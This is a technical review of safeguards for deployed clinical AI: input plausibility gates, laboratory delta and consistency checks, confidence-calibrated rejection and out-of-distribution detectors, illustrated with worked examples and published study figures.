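# Input plausibility gates and confidence-calibrated rejection as defences for deployed clinical AI

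## How clinical AI takes in data, and how its inputs go wrong

Input plausibility gates and confidence-calibrated rejection are two safeguards that can stop a clinical AI system from answering. A gate sits before or beside the model and blocks or flags any input that could not be valid data for the task, such as a knee X-ray sent to a lung model or a heart rate of 900. With rejection, the system gives each of the model's answers a confidence score, which estimates how likely the answer is to be right, and withholds the answer if the score is too low. This only makes sense if the scores are calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 90% of the answers given 90% confidence are right.

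Both safeguards exist because most medical AI models return an answer for any input, and the inputs they receive in routine hospital use are messier than the data developers use to train and test them.

### From scanner to report, and from record to risk score

*A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results* (Jorg, Halfmann and colleagues, 2024) describes how the university hospital in Mainz processes a chest X-ray. The scanner sends the image to the hospital's picture archive (PACS), which automatically forwards it to a commercial AI tool. The tool marks findings such as fluid around the lung and rates the probability of each as high, medium or low. The results arrive on average about five minutes after the examination and fill in a report template. A radiologist confirms, edits or rejects each AI finding, adds whatever the tool missed, and releases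 the report to the referring doctors.

Other hospitals arrange the steps differently. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a server that checks each CT study and selects which algorithm, if any, to run on each series of images. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025) describes a generative model that drafts the report from the image and data in the patient's record.

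Inputs can be checked at two points along this route. Every medical image file has a header, a set of text fields for things like body part and viewing angle, which the software that routes the file can read. A separate program can also examine the image itself before the model runs. After the model runs, software can hold back a low-confidence result, and the radiologist can still reject it. Jorg and colleagues point out that some installations write AI results straight into the archive, where referring doctors can open them before any radiologist has looked. In those installations, only an automatic safeguard can stop a false finding from reaching the doctor treating the patient before a radiologist sees it.

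Headers are a weak basis for checking. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), five radiology societies warn that header data is often incomplete and that study names vary too much to route images reliably. They suggest using image-recognition software to identify the body part instead. In *AI-Based CXR First Reading* (2023), Vasilev, Vladzymyrskyy and colleagues report on a commercial chest X-ray tool they ran across Moscow's public clinics in late 2020. The tool accepted only frontal views and relied on header tags to find them. Of the 5,373 studies it processed, the team later had to discard 621 (11.6%) because they were side views, showed a rotated patient or covered a different part of the body. These faults were counted together, so it's unclear how many a correct header would have caught, since an image of a rotated patient can still have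 a correct header.

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, list deterioration, complications and death among the outcomes that models predict from hospital records, laboratory values and physiological signals. To calculate a simple risk score, software pulls the patient's latest values, converts units and fills any gaps, often with a typical value. It multiplies each value by a weight learned from past patients, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. If the probability passes a threshold, the software sends an alert.

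Suppose the weight on lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, is 0.3 per unit, and someone enters 31 instead of 3.1. The model's weighted sum rises by 8.4, which in a standard logistic model multiplies the odds by more than 4,000. For a patient whose true risk is 5%, the model would estimate 99.6%. A range check on the raw value would easily catch this error, but it has to run before the software fills in missing values, because a filled-in value always looks plausible. The natural point to withhold an answer is after the software calculates the score and before it issues an alert.

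### Why an ordinary classifier always answers

A classifier that picks one diagnosis from a list usually ends in a function called softmax. The network first computes a raw score *z* for each class, and softmax converts the raw scores into shares:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model with three classes (pneumonia, fluid around the lung, normal) is given a photograph of a cat and produces raw scores of 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5. The exponentials of these scores are 3.32, 1.35 and 0.61, and dividing each by their total gives 63%, 26% and 11%. The model's top result for the photograph is therefore pneumonia, at 63%. The shares must add up to 100%, and the model has no class for "none of these".

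Softmax also discards the overall level of the raw scores. Only the differences between them matter, so subtracting ten from all three leaves the shares unchanged. If a cat did produce unusually low scores for all three classes, the shares would not show it.

Chest X-ray models often use a sigmoid function, 1/(1+e^−x), instead of softmax because one patient can have several findings at once. The sigmoid converts each raw score separately, so every finding can score near zero. That did not prevent false findings in a test by Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022), described in *A knee cannot have lung disease*. They trained a version of CheXnet, a widely used research model, only on chest X-rays and then tested it with three sets of 3,860 radiographs of hands, arms and other body parts. The model classified every one as having lung disease, partly because it had no rule for refusing an image.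 But the confident findings are a real failure. The team's explanation is that a model trained only on chests produces scores that are conditional on the image showing a chest.

### Five kinds of bad input

*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) sorts the images that a diagnostic model should refuse into three groups: those unrelated to the task, those that staff prepared incorrectly, and those showing something absent from the training data, such as a new disease. The list should also include ambiguous and adversarial inputs. The paper calls all three of its groups "out-of-distribution", and the categories do overlap, since a cat photograph is both invalid and unlike the training data. The distinctions still matter because a safeguard that catches one kind of input can be useless against another.

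Plausibility gates guard against invalid inputs, which could never be data for the task. Wollek and colleagues give the example of a patient who has knee and chest X-rays in one visit and whose image labels get swapped. A false finding on the knee image can then move it up the reading list while a patient with a collapsed lung waits. *A radiographic, deep transfer learning framework, adapted to estimate lung opacities* reports 112 scanned documents among 83,197 hospital X-ray files.

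Some inputs are the right kind of image but poor quality. *Suboptimal Chest Radiography and Artificial Intelligence* includes examples of chest films that cut off the top of the lungs, are overexposed or underexposed, or have the patient's chin or necklace covering part of the lung. A gate can also handle these, but only if it measures image quality.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, in the narrower sense used here, comes from a population or disease that the training data lacked. It can still be valid and technically perfect. The Moscow trial ran during the COVID-19 pandemic with a tool that could not diagnose viral pneumonia, and Vasilev and colleagues think this may have affected their results. Record-based models have the same weakness. Alerts from one widely used sepsis model more than doubled in the weeks after the first COVID-19 admissions. A plausibility gate would not stop these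 inputs, because every value is possible. Catching them is the role of an OOD detector, which measures how far an input lies from the training data.

Ambiguous inputs are valid, clear and familiar, but experts still disagree about them. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) cites a study in which agreement between readers of chest X-rays ranged from 0.24 to 0.63, depending on the finding, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It also cites a study in which radiologists reached consensus on 41.8% of assessments after independent readings and on 96.8% after a formal process for settling disagreements. Confidence-based rejection suits these cases best, provided the model's confidence score drops when the evidence is mixed.

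An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make the model err. The change can be too small for a person to notice, so a plausibility gate may let it through. Rejecting low-confidence predictions does not help if the attacker has also raised the confidence score. Some detectors are built to catch adversarial inputs, but an adaptive attacker, who knows about the detector, can design the input to pass it too.

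The motives for tampering depend on what the model's output is used for. If an insurer's software approves payment based on a scan, a dishonest clinic gains by altering the scan. If a hospital sorts its reading list by AI urgency score, someone could alter an image to have it read sooner. A saboteur might want to harm a patient, extort a hospital or discredit a vendor. The clinic has the easiest access because it submits its own images. It can also do something simpler than an adversarial attack and submit a genuine scan of a different, sicker patient, which a detector of altered pixels would not flag.

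### Measuring a safeguard

Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, report numbers that illustrate the basic measures unusually clearly. They tested a commercial tool on 300 radiographs from mock radiology examinations. The tool was certified for chests and limbs but not for skulls, spines or abdomens, and 42 of the images were outside its scope.

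| | Tool declined | Tool answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the tool's scope | 41 | 1 | 42 |
| Within scope | 0 | 258 | 258 |
| Total | 41 | 259 | 300 |

Sensitivity is the share of bad inputs that the safeguard catches, here 41 of 42, or 98%. The false-alarm rate is the share of good inputs that it stops by mistake, here zero. Coverage is the share of all inputs that the system answers, here 259 of 300, or 86%. The safeguard missed one bad input, a normal X-ray of a child's abdomen, which the tool read as showing a collapsed lung.

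This is close to perfect as a gate, but 53 of the 259 answers were wrong. The selective risk, which is the error rate among answered cases, was therefore 20%. Nearly all of these mistakes were on images the tool was meant to read, so no input gate could have prevented them, but a confidence rule could have prevented some. The tool marks each positive finding as certain or doubtful. The certain findings were right in 92 of 104 cases, and the doubtful ones, which included the child's abdomen, in 20 of 39. If the tool had declined to answer whenever it marked a finding doubtful, coverage would have fallen to 73% and selective risk to 15%.

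A low false-alarm rate matters most when bad inputs are rare. Of the 83,197 files, 112 were scanned documents. A gate that wrongly stopped 1% of the other files would hold up about 830 of them to catch at most 112 scanned documents.

Most detectors give a score rather than a yes or no, so their performance depends on the cut-off. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all cut-offs in one number. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad input above a random good one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Researchers use the same measure for diagnosis, with diseased and healthy patients in place of bad and good inputs. In Moscow the chest X-ray tool had an AUROC of 94% on 73 carefully chosen cases and 84% on the 4,752 live studies that remained after the team removed the faulty ones. Bad inputs therefore can't explain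 the drop, which Vasilev and colleagues attribute mainly to false alarms over minor findings and to missed opacities and nodules. Kulkarni and colleagues caution that an AUROC can look too good when one class is rare, as faulty inputs usually are.

### What device-safety records show

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Of 266 reports on machine-learning devices between 2015 and October 2021, 218 (82%) concerned problems with getting data into the device. These reports are weak evidence that hospitals need input gates. In 203 of the 218, the device captured no data at all, mostly because of mechanical failures, and one model of mammography machine accounted for 184 reports. Only 15 reports described data that arrived with errors in it, such as artefacts or missing parts of the image.

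Mistakes in using the devices were rarer, at 18 reports, but 10 of those involved harm to a patient. In five reports, people having a heart attack got a "normal sinus rhythm" reading from a home heart monitor, which checks for irregular rhythms and cannot detect a heart attack. Neither an input gate nor a confidence threshold would have helped, since the signal may have been valid and the reading correct.

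Newer counts are larger but not much more informative. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023 to AI devices, and two products account for 594 of them. One of the two identifies microbes by comparing a sample with a library of known profiles. Many of its errors appear to stem from limits in that library, which looks a lot like the OOD problem. All 943 reports lack the location of the event, and no FDA category is a good fit for a model that performs poorly on a new population. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) counts 1,401 reports on AI devices from 2021 to October 2025, at least 115 of which mention software, algorithms or programming. One alleges that prenatal ultrasound software attached the wrong labels to fetal body parts; the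 manufacturer's owner replied that the report indicates no safety issue.

Recall data are no better for isolating bad inputs. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled by August 2024. The recorded problems most often concerned how people used the device (12 devices), its software (11) or its output (10). As *From model failure to system harm* (2026) makes clear, none of these figures can be turned into a rate of harm, because the number of times clinicians used the devices is missing.

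None of these tallies includes a deliberate attack. The evidence that such attacks can work comes from experiments, and the motives above remain hypothetical. But the tallies would probably miss a real attack, because the FDA sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and a successful attack would look like an ordinary misdiagnosis in the file.

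## Checks on whether an input is plausible

A value is plausible if it could be true of the patient, given the rest of the record and the order of events. This is roughly the definition in *Electronic Health Record Data Quality and Performance Assessments*. *A Harmonized Data Quality Assessment Terminology and Framework* (Kahn et al., 2016) separates plausibility from conformance (the entry has the right format) and completeness (the entry is present). A heart rate entered as "eighty" fails on conformance, a blank fails on completeness, and 900 fails on plausibility.

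An entry can pass all of these checks and still be false. If a nurse types 80 for a patient whose heart is beating at 130, the entry is well formed, present and plausible, but wrong. Kahn and colleagues also distinguish verification, which compares data with what the organisation already holds, from validation, which compares them with an accepted gold standard. A gate can usually only verify, because it must accept or reject an input before anyone has taken a second blood sample or repeated the scan.

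Many plausibility rules come from people who clean research databases. OHDSI, an international network for research on health records, publishes a check that counts how many values in a field exceed a set maximum, such as 365 days' supply of a drug. The default tolerance is 1% of records. A gate makes the same comparison for one patient at a time. Its mistakes are more serious because dropping a value changes the model's output for someone who is being treated, whereas a researcher who drops a few odd rows loses only a little data.

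### One record through the checks

Suppose a hospital model predicts deterioration from a chest X-ray and blood results. An invented patient, a woman of 70, has a new film and these results:

| | Two days ago | Today | Change | Change limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium (mmol/L) | 4.2 | 7.4 | +76% | −19% to +22% |
| Calcium (mg/dL) | 9.2 | 6.9 | −25% | −10% to +10% |
| Alkaline phosphatase (U/L) | 80 | 40 | −50% | −39% to +38% |
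| Sodium (mmol/L) | 140 | 140 | 0% | −4% to +4% |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0% | −25% to +40% |

**File header, body part and view.** The simplest rule is to run the model only if the header lists "chest" and "frontal". Her film's header lists "chest" but gives no view, which is common. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) reports that one descriptive header field contained the view in only 56.5% of 22,274 radiographs. Relying on that field would also have mislabelled a side view as frontal in 2.9% of those cases. Body-part labels are unreliable too. *Deep Learning–driven classification of external DICOM studies for PACS archiving* cites a study that found them wrong in 15.3% of cases.

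A gate can check the image itself instead. In *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification*, Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues (2025) trained one model to identify the body part and another to identify the view and rotation of chest films. At a hospital that had supplied no training images, radiologists had to change 12.8% of the body-part labels taken from headers, while the model classified 98.5% of the images correctly. The invented patient's film passes as an upright, frontal chest film. But the body-part model has no category for "not a radiograph", so a gate for arbitrary images needs an additional check, such as a statistical OOD detector or a vision-language model.

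**Physiological limits.** *Machine Learning Prediction of Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia From Electronic Health Records* excludes potassium below 1.3 or above 9.0 mmol/L, sodium below 100 or above 191 mmol/L, and blood pH below 6.8 or above 7.8, based on published limits of what is compatible with life. A potassium of 7.4 mmol/L is dangerous but possible, so it passes. Limits this wide catch little besides gross errors, such as 74 typed for 7.4.

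**Rate of change.** Laboratories call this a delta check. The usual calculation is

$$D = \frac{\text{current result} - \text{previous result}}{\text{previous result}} \times 100\%$$

The change limits in the table come from Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*. They calculated *D* for each pair of consecutive results in a year of inpatient data from a Barcelona hospital, and set the limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles. The invented patient's changes in potassium, calcium and alkaline phosphatase all fall outside these limits.

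Another method starts from how much a result varies when nothing is wrong. Çinpolat (2026), in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, describes a Turkish hospital laboratory that uses

$$RCV = Z\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{CV_A^2 + CV_W^2}$$

where *CV<sub>A</sub>* is the variation of the measuring equipment, *CV<sub>W</sub>* is the normal variation within one person, and *Z* is about 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives a tighter limit for potassium, 14.4%, because it leaves out the swings that illness and treatment cause in inpatients.

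Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro tested their limits on 43 laboratory reports with real errors: 31 from samples contaminated by an intravenous drip and 12 from samples with the wrong patient's name. The potassium limits alone caught 27 of the 42 reports that included potassium, and all the limits together caught all 43. But laboratory staff had already noticed these errors with their existing checks, and nobody knows how many errors those checks missed. By design, the limits also flag about 10% of results for each test. A combination of five tests was enough to catch every error, but if the five varied independently, 41% of reports would have at least one result flagged. They don't, so the real figure is probably lower, though it can't be below about 10%.

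**Consistency between fields.** Her other results suggest that the jump in potassium is not real. Kidney failure, for example, could raise potassium, but it would also raise creatinine, and hers has not changed. Her calcium and alkaline phosphatase have dropped, which points to contamination with EDTA, a preservative that some blood tubes contain as a potassium salt. If a little EDTA gets into the wrong tube, it adds potassium and binds calcium and magnesium. It also binds zinc, which alkaline phosphatase needs in order to work, as *Pathophysiology and causes of hyperkalemia* explains. To catch this, Çinpolat's laboratory holds results if potassium is above 7 mmol/L and either calcium is below 8 mg/dL, alkaline phosphatase is below 50 U/L or magnesium is below 1.2 mg/dL. Her record would be held on two of these grounds.

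The rule would miss milder contamination. *The Order of Draw during Blood Collection* describes a study that measured EDTA directly in 117 samples with potassium of 6.0 or more and found it in 28. In another study, routine screening identified only 9 contaminated samples among 289 with high potassium. The two laboratories may have had different rates of contamination, but the first study also concluded that only direct measurement reliably detects small amounts of EDTA.

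Other consistency rules have done no better. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* describes one that flagged samples with very high glucose but an otherwise unremarkable balance of salts, a sign of contamination from a sugar drip. In use, it detected 14 of 43 contaminated samples.

**Image quality.** Selby and colleagues' pipeline also scores the quality of chest films. It flagged only 34% of the poor ones, with a false-alarm rate of 3.3%. Nearly all the misses were films with scratches or missing pixels, which its measures do not cover. With those films excluded, it caught all the blurred, low-contrast and badly framed ones. A quality gate can therefore be excellent at detecting the faults its designers anticipated but still miss others. The invented patient's film is sharp and shows both lungs. Her blood sample is also normal on its own quality measure,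 an index of how many red cells have burst and leaked potassium.

The right response to her record is to withhold the potassium and take new blood. A second sample usually shows whether the first reading was right, but not always. *Severe Hyperkalemia With a Normal Electrocardiogram* describes a man whose potassium measured 7.1 and then 7.4 on repeat testing. Both readings were false, caused by an extremely high white-cell count. The clue was a heart tracing with none of the changes that potassium that high usually causes.

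These checks take staff time. In Çinpolat's laboratory, the software sends any result that breaks a rule to a specialist, along with the name of the rule. It released 71% of individual results automatically, but only 21% of tubes had every result cleared. It holds so many results because its limits are close to the normal range. An AI gate with rules this strict would have very low coverage if it refused to run whenever a single input broke one.

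### Whom eye-screening devices turn away

Image-quality gates have been used without a doctor's oversight mostly in screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes IDx-DR, which the FDA approved in 2018 as the first autonomous diagnostic AI, meaning that no physician reads the photographs before the patient gets a result. The operator photographs both eyes, and the software checks that the set is complete and clear enough before grading the disease. If the check fails, the operator can try again or refer the patient to an eye clinic.

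IDx-DR's main trial, with 900 patients, gave a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Neither figure accounts for the burden of turning patients away, which many studies leave out. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which about 31 studies had excluded ungradable images from their results. Excluding these images can make a device look more accurate than it is, because they are the hard ones.

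Where researchers report the share of patients who get no result, it varies a great deal. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* reports that 7.8% of patients could not get an IDx-DR result because images were missing, compared with 5.7% for RetCAD, a rival device. Both figures count missing images, before any judgement about image quality. IDx-DR needs exactly two images of each eye, so it cannot assess a patient with one eye, whereas RetCAD accepts one to eight images per eye and can grade a single eye. Some of the difference between devices therefore results from a choice about the required format.

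At the other extreme, *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* tested a third device, EyeArt, on 1,996 images from 499 people. Only four images were ungradable, all because of cataracts, and one person got no result. The low number may reflect good photographs, since every image came from the same camera model under the same lighting.

A low rejection rate can also mean that the gate hardly works. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, an AI system in India accepted 682 of 686 eyes. Human graders judged 50 of the 686 ungradable, but the system rejected only 4 of these and graded the other 46. It accepted all 21 of the ungradable eyes that had cataracts. A cataract is a reason to see an eye doctor whatever the state of the retina, so correctly rejecting these eyes would have been useful to the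 patients.

The human standard for image quality isn't fixed either. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* counts an image as ungradable whenever its two quality graders disagree, which would make any device look more lenient. A strict gate also has drawbacks, as clinics in Thailand found when a device rejected many of their photographs.

### Glucose readings and insulin doses

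Automated insulin pumps need plausibility checks more urgently than most systems, because the software acts on each reading without waiting for a person to approve the dose. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm sets the dose. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* warns that if the sensor reads far too high, the pump gives too much insulin and the patient's glucose can fall dangerously low. The patient gets too little insulin if the reading is too low.

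A range check is little help here, since a reading of 180 mg/dL is plausible whether or not it is correct. But software can check whether the continuous series of glucose readings is consistent with the pump's record of insulin delivered. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* describes two faults that such a check might find. One is pressure on the sensor, for example when a patient sleeps on it, which distorts the reading. The other is a failed infusion set, the tube and needle that carry the insulin. The pump then logs doses that never reached the body, while glucose keeps rising.

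*Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation* describes an algorithm for detecting the second fault. It tracks glucose and insulin over two moving time windows and sounds an alarm when their combined pattern crosses fixed thresholds. On data from 20 patients and 62 infusion sets, it caught 71.8% of failures and gave 0.28 false alarms a day. Patients normally change the set every three days, so that is a little under one false alarm per set. This rate is tolerable if the patient only has to check the tube, but much less so if the pump stops dosing at every alarm. The paper provides only limited evidence that the algorithm works when the pump sets doses automatically, which is where a missed fault matters most.

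### The true extreme value

Very sick patients have very abnormal results, which a gate built to remove errors may also remove. *Predicting Flow Rate Escalation for Pediatric Patients on High Flow Nasal Cannula* describes a model for children who need help with breathing. Before training, the team removed 1.7% of recordings as outliers, including any blood oxygen level below 60%. Most such readings probably come from a loose sensor, but some may be real, and the children who have them are among those who most need an accurate prediction.

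The harm from rejecting a correct value depends on what the software does next. Suppose a patient's lactate really is 20, and the simple risk score described earlier, with a weight of 0.3 per unit of lactate, puts their risk at 90%. If the gate discards anything above 15 and the software fills the gap with a typical 1.5, the weighted sum falls by 5.55. The odds shrink by a factor of about 257 and the estimated risk drops to 3%, so the software rates a very sick patient as low risk without warning anyone.

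Plausibility checks can remove true extreme values even when developers try to keep them. *Dynamic prognostic prediction in sepsis using longitudinal blood gas trajectories* used looser statistical limits than usual to keep true extremes, but still treated outlying values of pH and potassium as missing, on the grounds that these were more likely to be errors. That may be right on average, but in sepsis a very low pH can be a sign that the patient is close to death.

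Flagging a doubtful value is safer than deleting it. The glucose-prediction study that supplied the potassium limits deleted only values outside its fixed limits. It marked other outliers with an extra variable, so that the model could learn that an odd value may mean a severe case. For laboratories, Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues (2025) advise in *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* that software should never release a critical result automatically, and that a person should check it and report it to the clinician at once. A clinical AI gate could likewise send extreme values to staff for urgent review. Stopping a true value would then be acceptable, because it would bring help sooner.

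### The false but ordinary value

A limit on a single value cannot stop a false value that looks normal. This can happen in blood counts when fluid from a drip dilutes the sample, which lowers every count by the same proportion. Maucione, McLamb and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts*, trained models to find diluted samples in a year of results from two US hospital systems. The models compared each blood count with the ones before and after it, and flagged about 2% of the inpatient counts they could assess. Laboratories had reported all the flagged counts without comment. The true share may be nearer 4%, since the models caught only 35–40% of the cases that experts identified.

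A typical diluted sample was 13–14% fluid. If a patient's true haemoglobin is 7.9 g/dL, a sample with 14% fluid will read 6.8, just below the common transfusion threshold of 7. That reading is unremarkable for a hospital patient and would pass the Barcelona delta check, which allows haemoglobin to fall by 18%. Maucione and colleagues judged that 6–9% of the transfusions they could assess were potentially unnecessary because of dilution. Their method can't serve as a gate because it needs the next blood sample, which arrives after the transfusion decision.

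Those errors are accidental, but someone who wants to mislead the model can choose false values that fit the rules. Liu (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, using a system that asks up to eight questions, chosen one at a time, and predicts whether a person will die within four years. The data came from a US health survey. Liu applied six standard attack methods, each at seven sizes of change, to the data of 1,000 people whom the system had classified correctly, and assumed the attacker knew the model completely.

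The altered answers had to satisfy 247 medical constraints in five categories: physiological limits, correlations between answers, conditional rules, consistency over time and demographic validity. The conditional rules required, for example, that a pregnant person be female and aged 15 to 50, and that someone with chronic lung disease have smoked or been exposed to fumes at work. If an altered record broke a constraint, software changed its values to the nearest ones that satisfied them all.

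On average, the weakest method changed the prediction for 33% of people and the strongest for 65%. The range was 18–37% with the smallest change, equivalent to about three years of age or 1.5 points of body-mass index, and 57–91% with the largest, though Liu accepts that a clinician would notice changes that large, such as a 20-year-old recorded as 60.

These figures probably overstate how easily an attacker could beat a good gate. The paper's reported 97.6% success in producing plausible records is the share of combinations of method and size that passed a first check of limits (41 of 42), not the share of records. Some of the constraints concern glucose and blood pressure, which are not among the 50 survey answers the model uses. Many of those answers are yes or no, and the paper describes no step that rounds altered answers back to yes or no. If the attack left "has diabetes" at 10% of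 the way from no to yes, a basic format check would reject it. The model was also a fairly weak target, since it was right 89% of the time and predicting survival for everyone would have been right about 95% of the time.

Better rules would not solve the underlying problem. A gate has to accept every real patient's record, so it must also accept a false record that matches one. People with different outcomes can also give very similar answers. Liu did not test whether a confidence threshold would have stopped any of the altered records that passed.

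## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector compares an input with the model's training data, whereas a plausibility gate checks it against rules that people wrote in advance. The detector could therefore stop a sharp, correctly labelled scan of a disease absent from that data. Most detectors catch gross differences but do poorly on subtle ones.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

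A model learns from pairs of inputs *x* and correct answers *y*, drawn from some distribution. An input is OOD if it comes from a different one. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, describe two common kinds of difference. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the right answer for a given input does not:

$$p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$$

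In a semantic shift, the new inputs belong to classes that were absent from the training data.

A changed scanner usually causes a covariate shift. The images may be brighter or noisier, but "pneumonia" still means the same thing and is still one of the model's possible answers, so the model may well be right. A disease missing from the training data causes a semantic shift. If a model can only answer "pneumonia", "fluid" or "normal", and the film shows only a tumour, every possible answer is wrong.

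Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, list seven things that can change in a medical image: the imaging method, the body area, the view, the image quality, the site's scanning protocol, the disease or structure of interest, and the group of patients. Some of these changes don't fit neatly into either kind of shift. For example, CT and MRI scans of the same person with Alzheimer's disease should lead to the same diagnosis, but a model trained on MRI has little chance of reading the CT scan.

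Researchers also grade OOD inputs as near or far. For a model that looks for Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI, *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) classes scans of brains with strokes or tumours as near OOD, along with CT scans of the same patients. It classes MRI scans of the heart and abdomen as far OOD. In eye screening, a far input might be a chest X-ray mixed in with retinal photographs, an error that *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) mentions. No sharp boundary separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and Anthony and colleagues point out that drawing one in advance would require a perfect detector.

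Researchers disagree about whether a detector should react to a changed scanner. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that it is often better for a model to cope with such changes than to flag them. Gutbrod and colleagues think that medical training data is often too scarce for that, so detecting the change can be more useful. They credit a detector for flagging scans from a scanner type that they held back from training. Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, instead count scans from a second hospital as familiar and penalise a detector for flagging them, so scores from the two benchmarks are not comparable.

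### Four families of detector

Each of the detectors below scores how unusual an input is and flags it if the score exceeds a cut-off. A developer might set the cut-off so that 5% of held-out familiar inputs exceed it; conformal prediction is a more formal version of this step. All four detectors can be added to a finished model without retraining it, which helps when a regulator has approved the model in a fixed form. They are designed for settings where nobody is deliberately trying to evade them.

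The simplest detectors use the model's own output. Maximum softmax probability is the share that softmax gives to the top class, and a low value counts as strange:

$$s(x) = \max_c \, p_c(x)$$

The energy score uses the raw scores *z* before softmax converts them, with a constant *T* that is often set to 1. A high value counts as strange:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{z_i/T}$$

The cat photograph in the earlier example has a maximum softmax of 63% and an energy of −1.66. Subtracting ten from all its raw scores would leave the softmax unchanged but raise the energy to 8.34. Neither score helps detect an unfamiliar image that happens to produce high raw scores.

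The second family looks inside the network. Before the final layer, a network has turned the image into a list of numbers called features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the training average *μ*, allowing for how the features normally vary together, which the covariance matrix *Σ* describes:

$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^T \, \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

Suppose there are only two features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together. If an image differs from the average by *a* on the first feature and *b* on the second, the formula becomes

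$$D^2 = \frac{a^2 - 1.6\,ab + b^2}{0.36}$$

| Image | *a* | *b* | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance | Training images at least this far out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +2 | 2.83 | 2.11 | 11% |
| B | +1 | −1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 0.7% |
| C | +2 | −2 | 2.83 | 6.32 | 2 in a billion |

The share in the last column is *e*^(−*D*²/2), assuming the features follow a bell curve. In a straight line, image B is half as far from the average as image A, but it is much stranger because its features differ from the average in opposite directions. With a 5% cut-off, the detector would flag B and C and accept A. For a model with several classes, the usual method is to measure the distance to each class average and take the smallest.

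Image A also shows a weakness of the distance, which discounts any change in a direction where the training images already vary a lot. Anthony and colleagues think this explains their results with photographs of skin lesions, some of which had ink marks that were absent from the training images. A Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, although black looks less like a lesion. Such colour differences lay mostly along high-variance directions. Most of the 40 detectors they tested did worse when the mark's colour was unlike that of the region the model had learned to examine. Removing the high-variance directions from the features reduced the problem for several detectors.

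Nearest-neighbour detectors drop the bell-curve assumption. They store the features of the training images and measure the distance from the new image, *f*(*x*), to its *k*-th closest training image, *f*(*z<sub>k</sub>*):

$$s(x) = \lVert f(x) - f(z_k) \rVert$$

Mahalanobis distance can miss unusual inputs when the training images form separate clumps, say one for each of two scanners. An image halfway between the clumps sits at the overall average, so its Mahalanobis distance could be close to zero even though its nearest neighbours are all far away.

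Density models, the fourth family, estimate how probable each input is under the training distribution. A normalizing flow does this by learning a reversible function *f* that turns the training data into a standard bell curve, where probabilities are easy to calculate:

$$\log p_X(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

The last term corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes the data. With a single feature that averages 10 and has a standard deviation of 2, the function could simply be (*x* − 10)/2. A value of 10 then has a density of 0.20 and a value of 16 has a density of 0.0022, about 90 times lower. Real flows chain together several steps that can bend the data in more complicated ways. In the type that Lotfi and colleagues use, each step leaves some of the features unchanged and uses them to work out how to scale and shift the others:

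$$y_{1:d} = x_{1:d}, \qquad y_{d+1:D} = x_{d+1:D} \odot e^{s(x_{1:d})} + t(x_{1:d})$$

Here *s* and *t* are small neural networks, and training adjusts them until the training data is as probable as possible.

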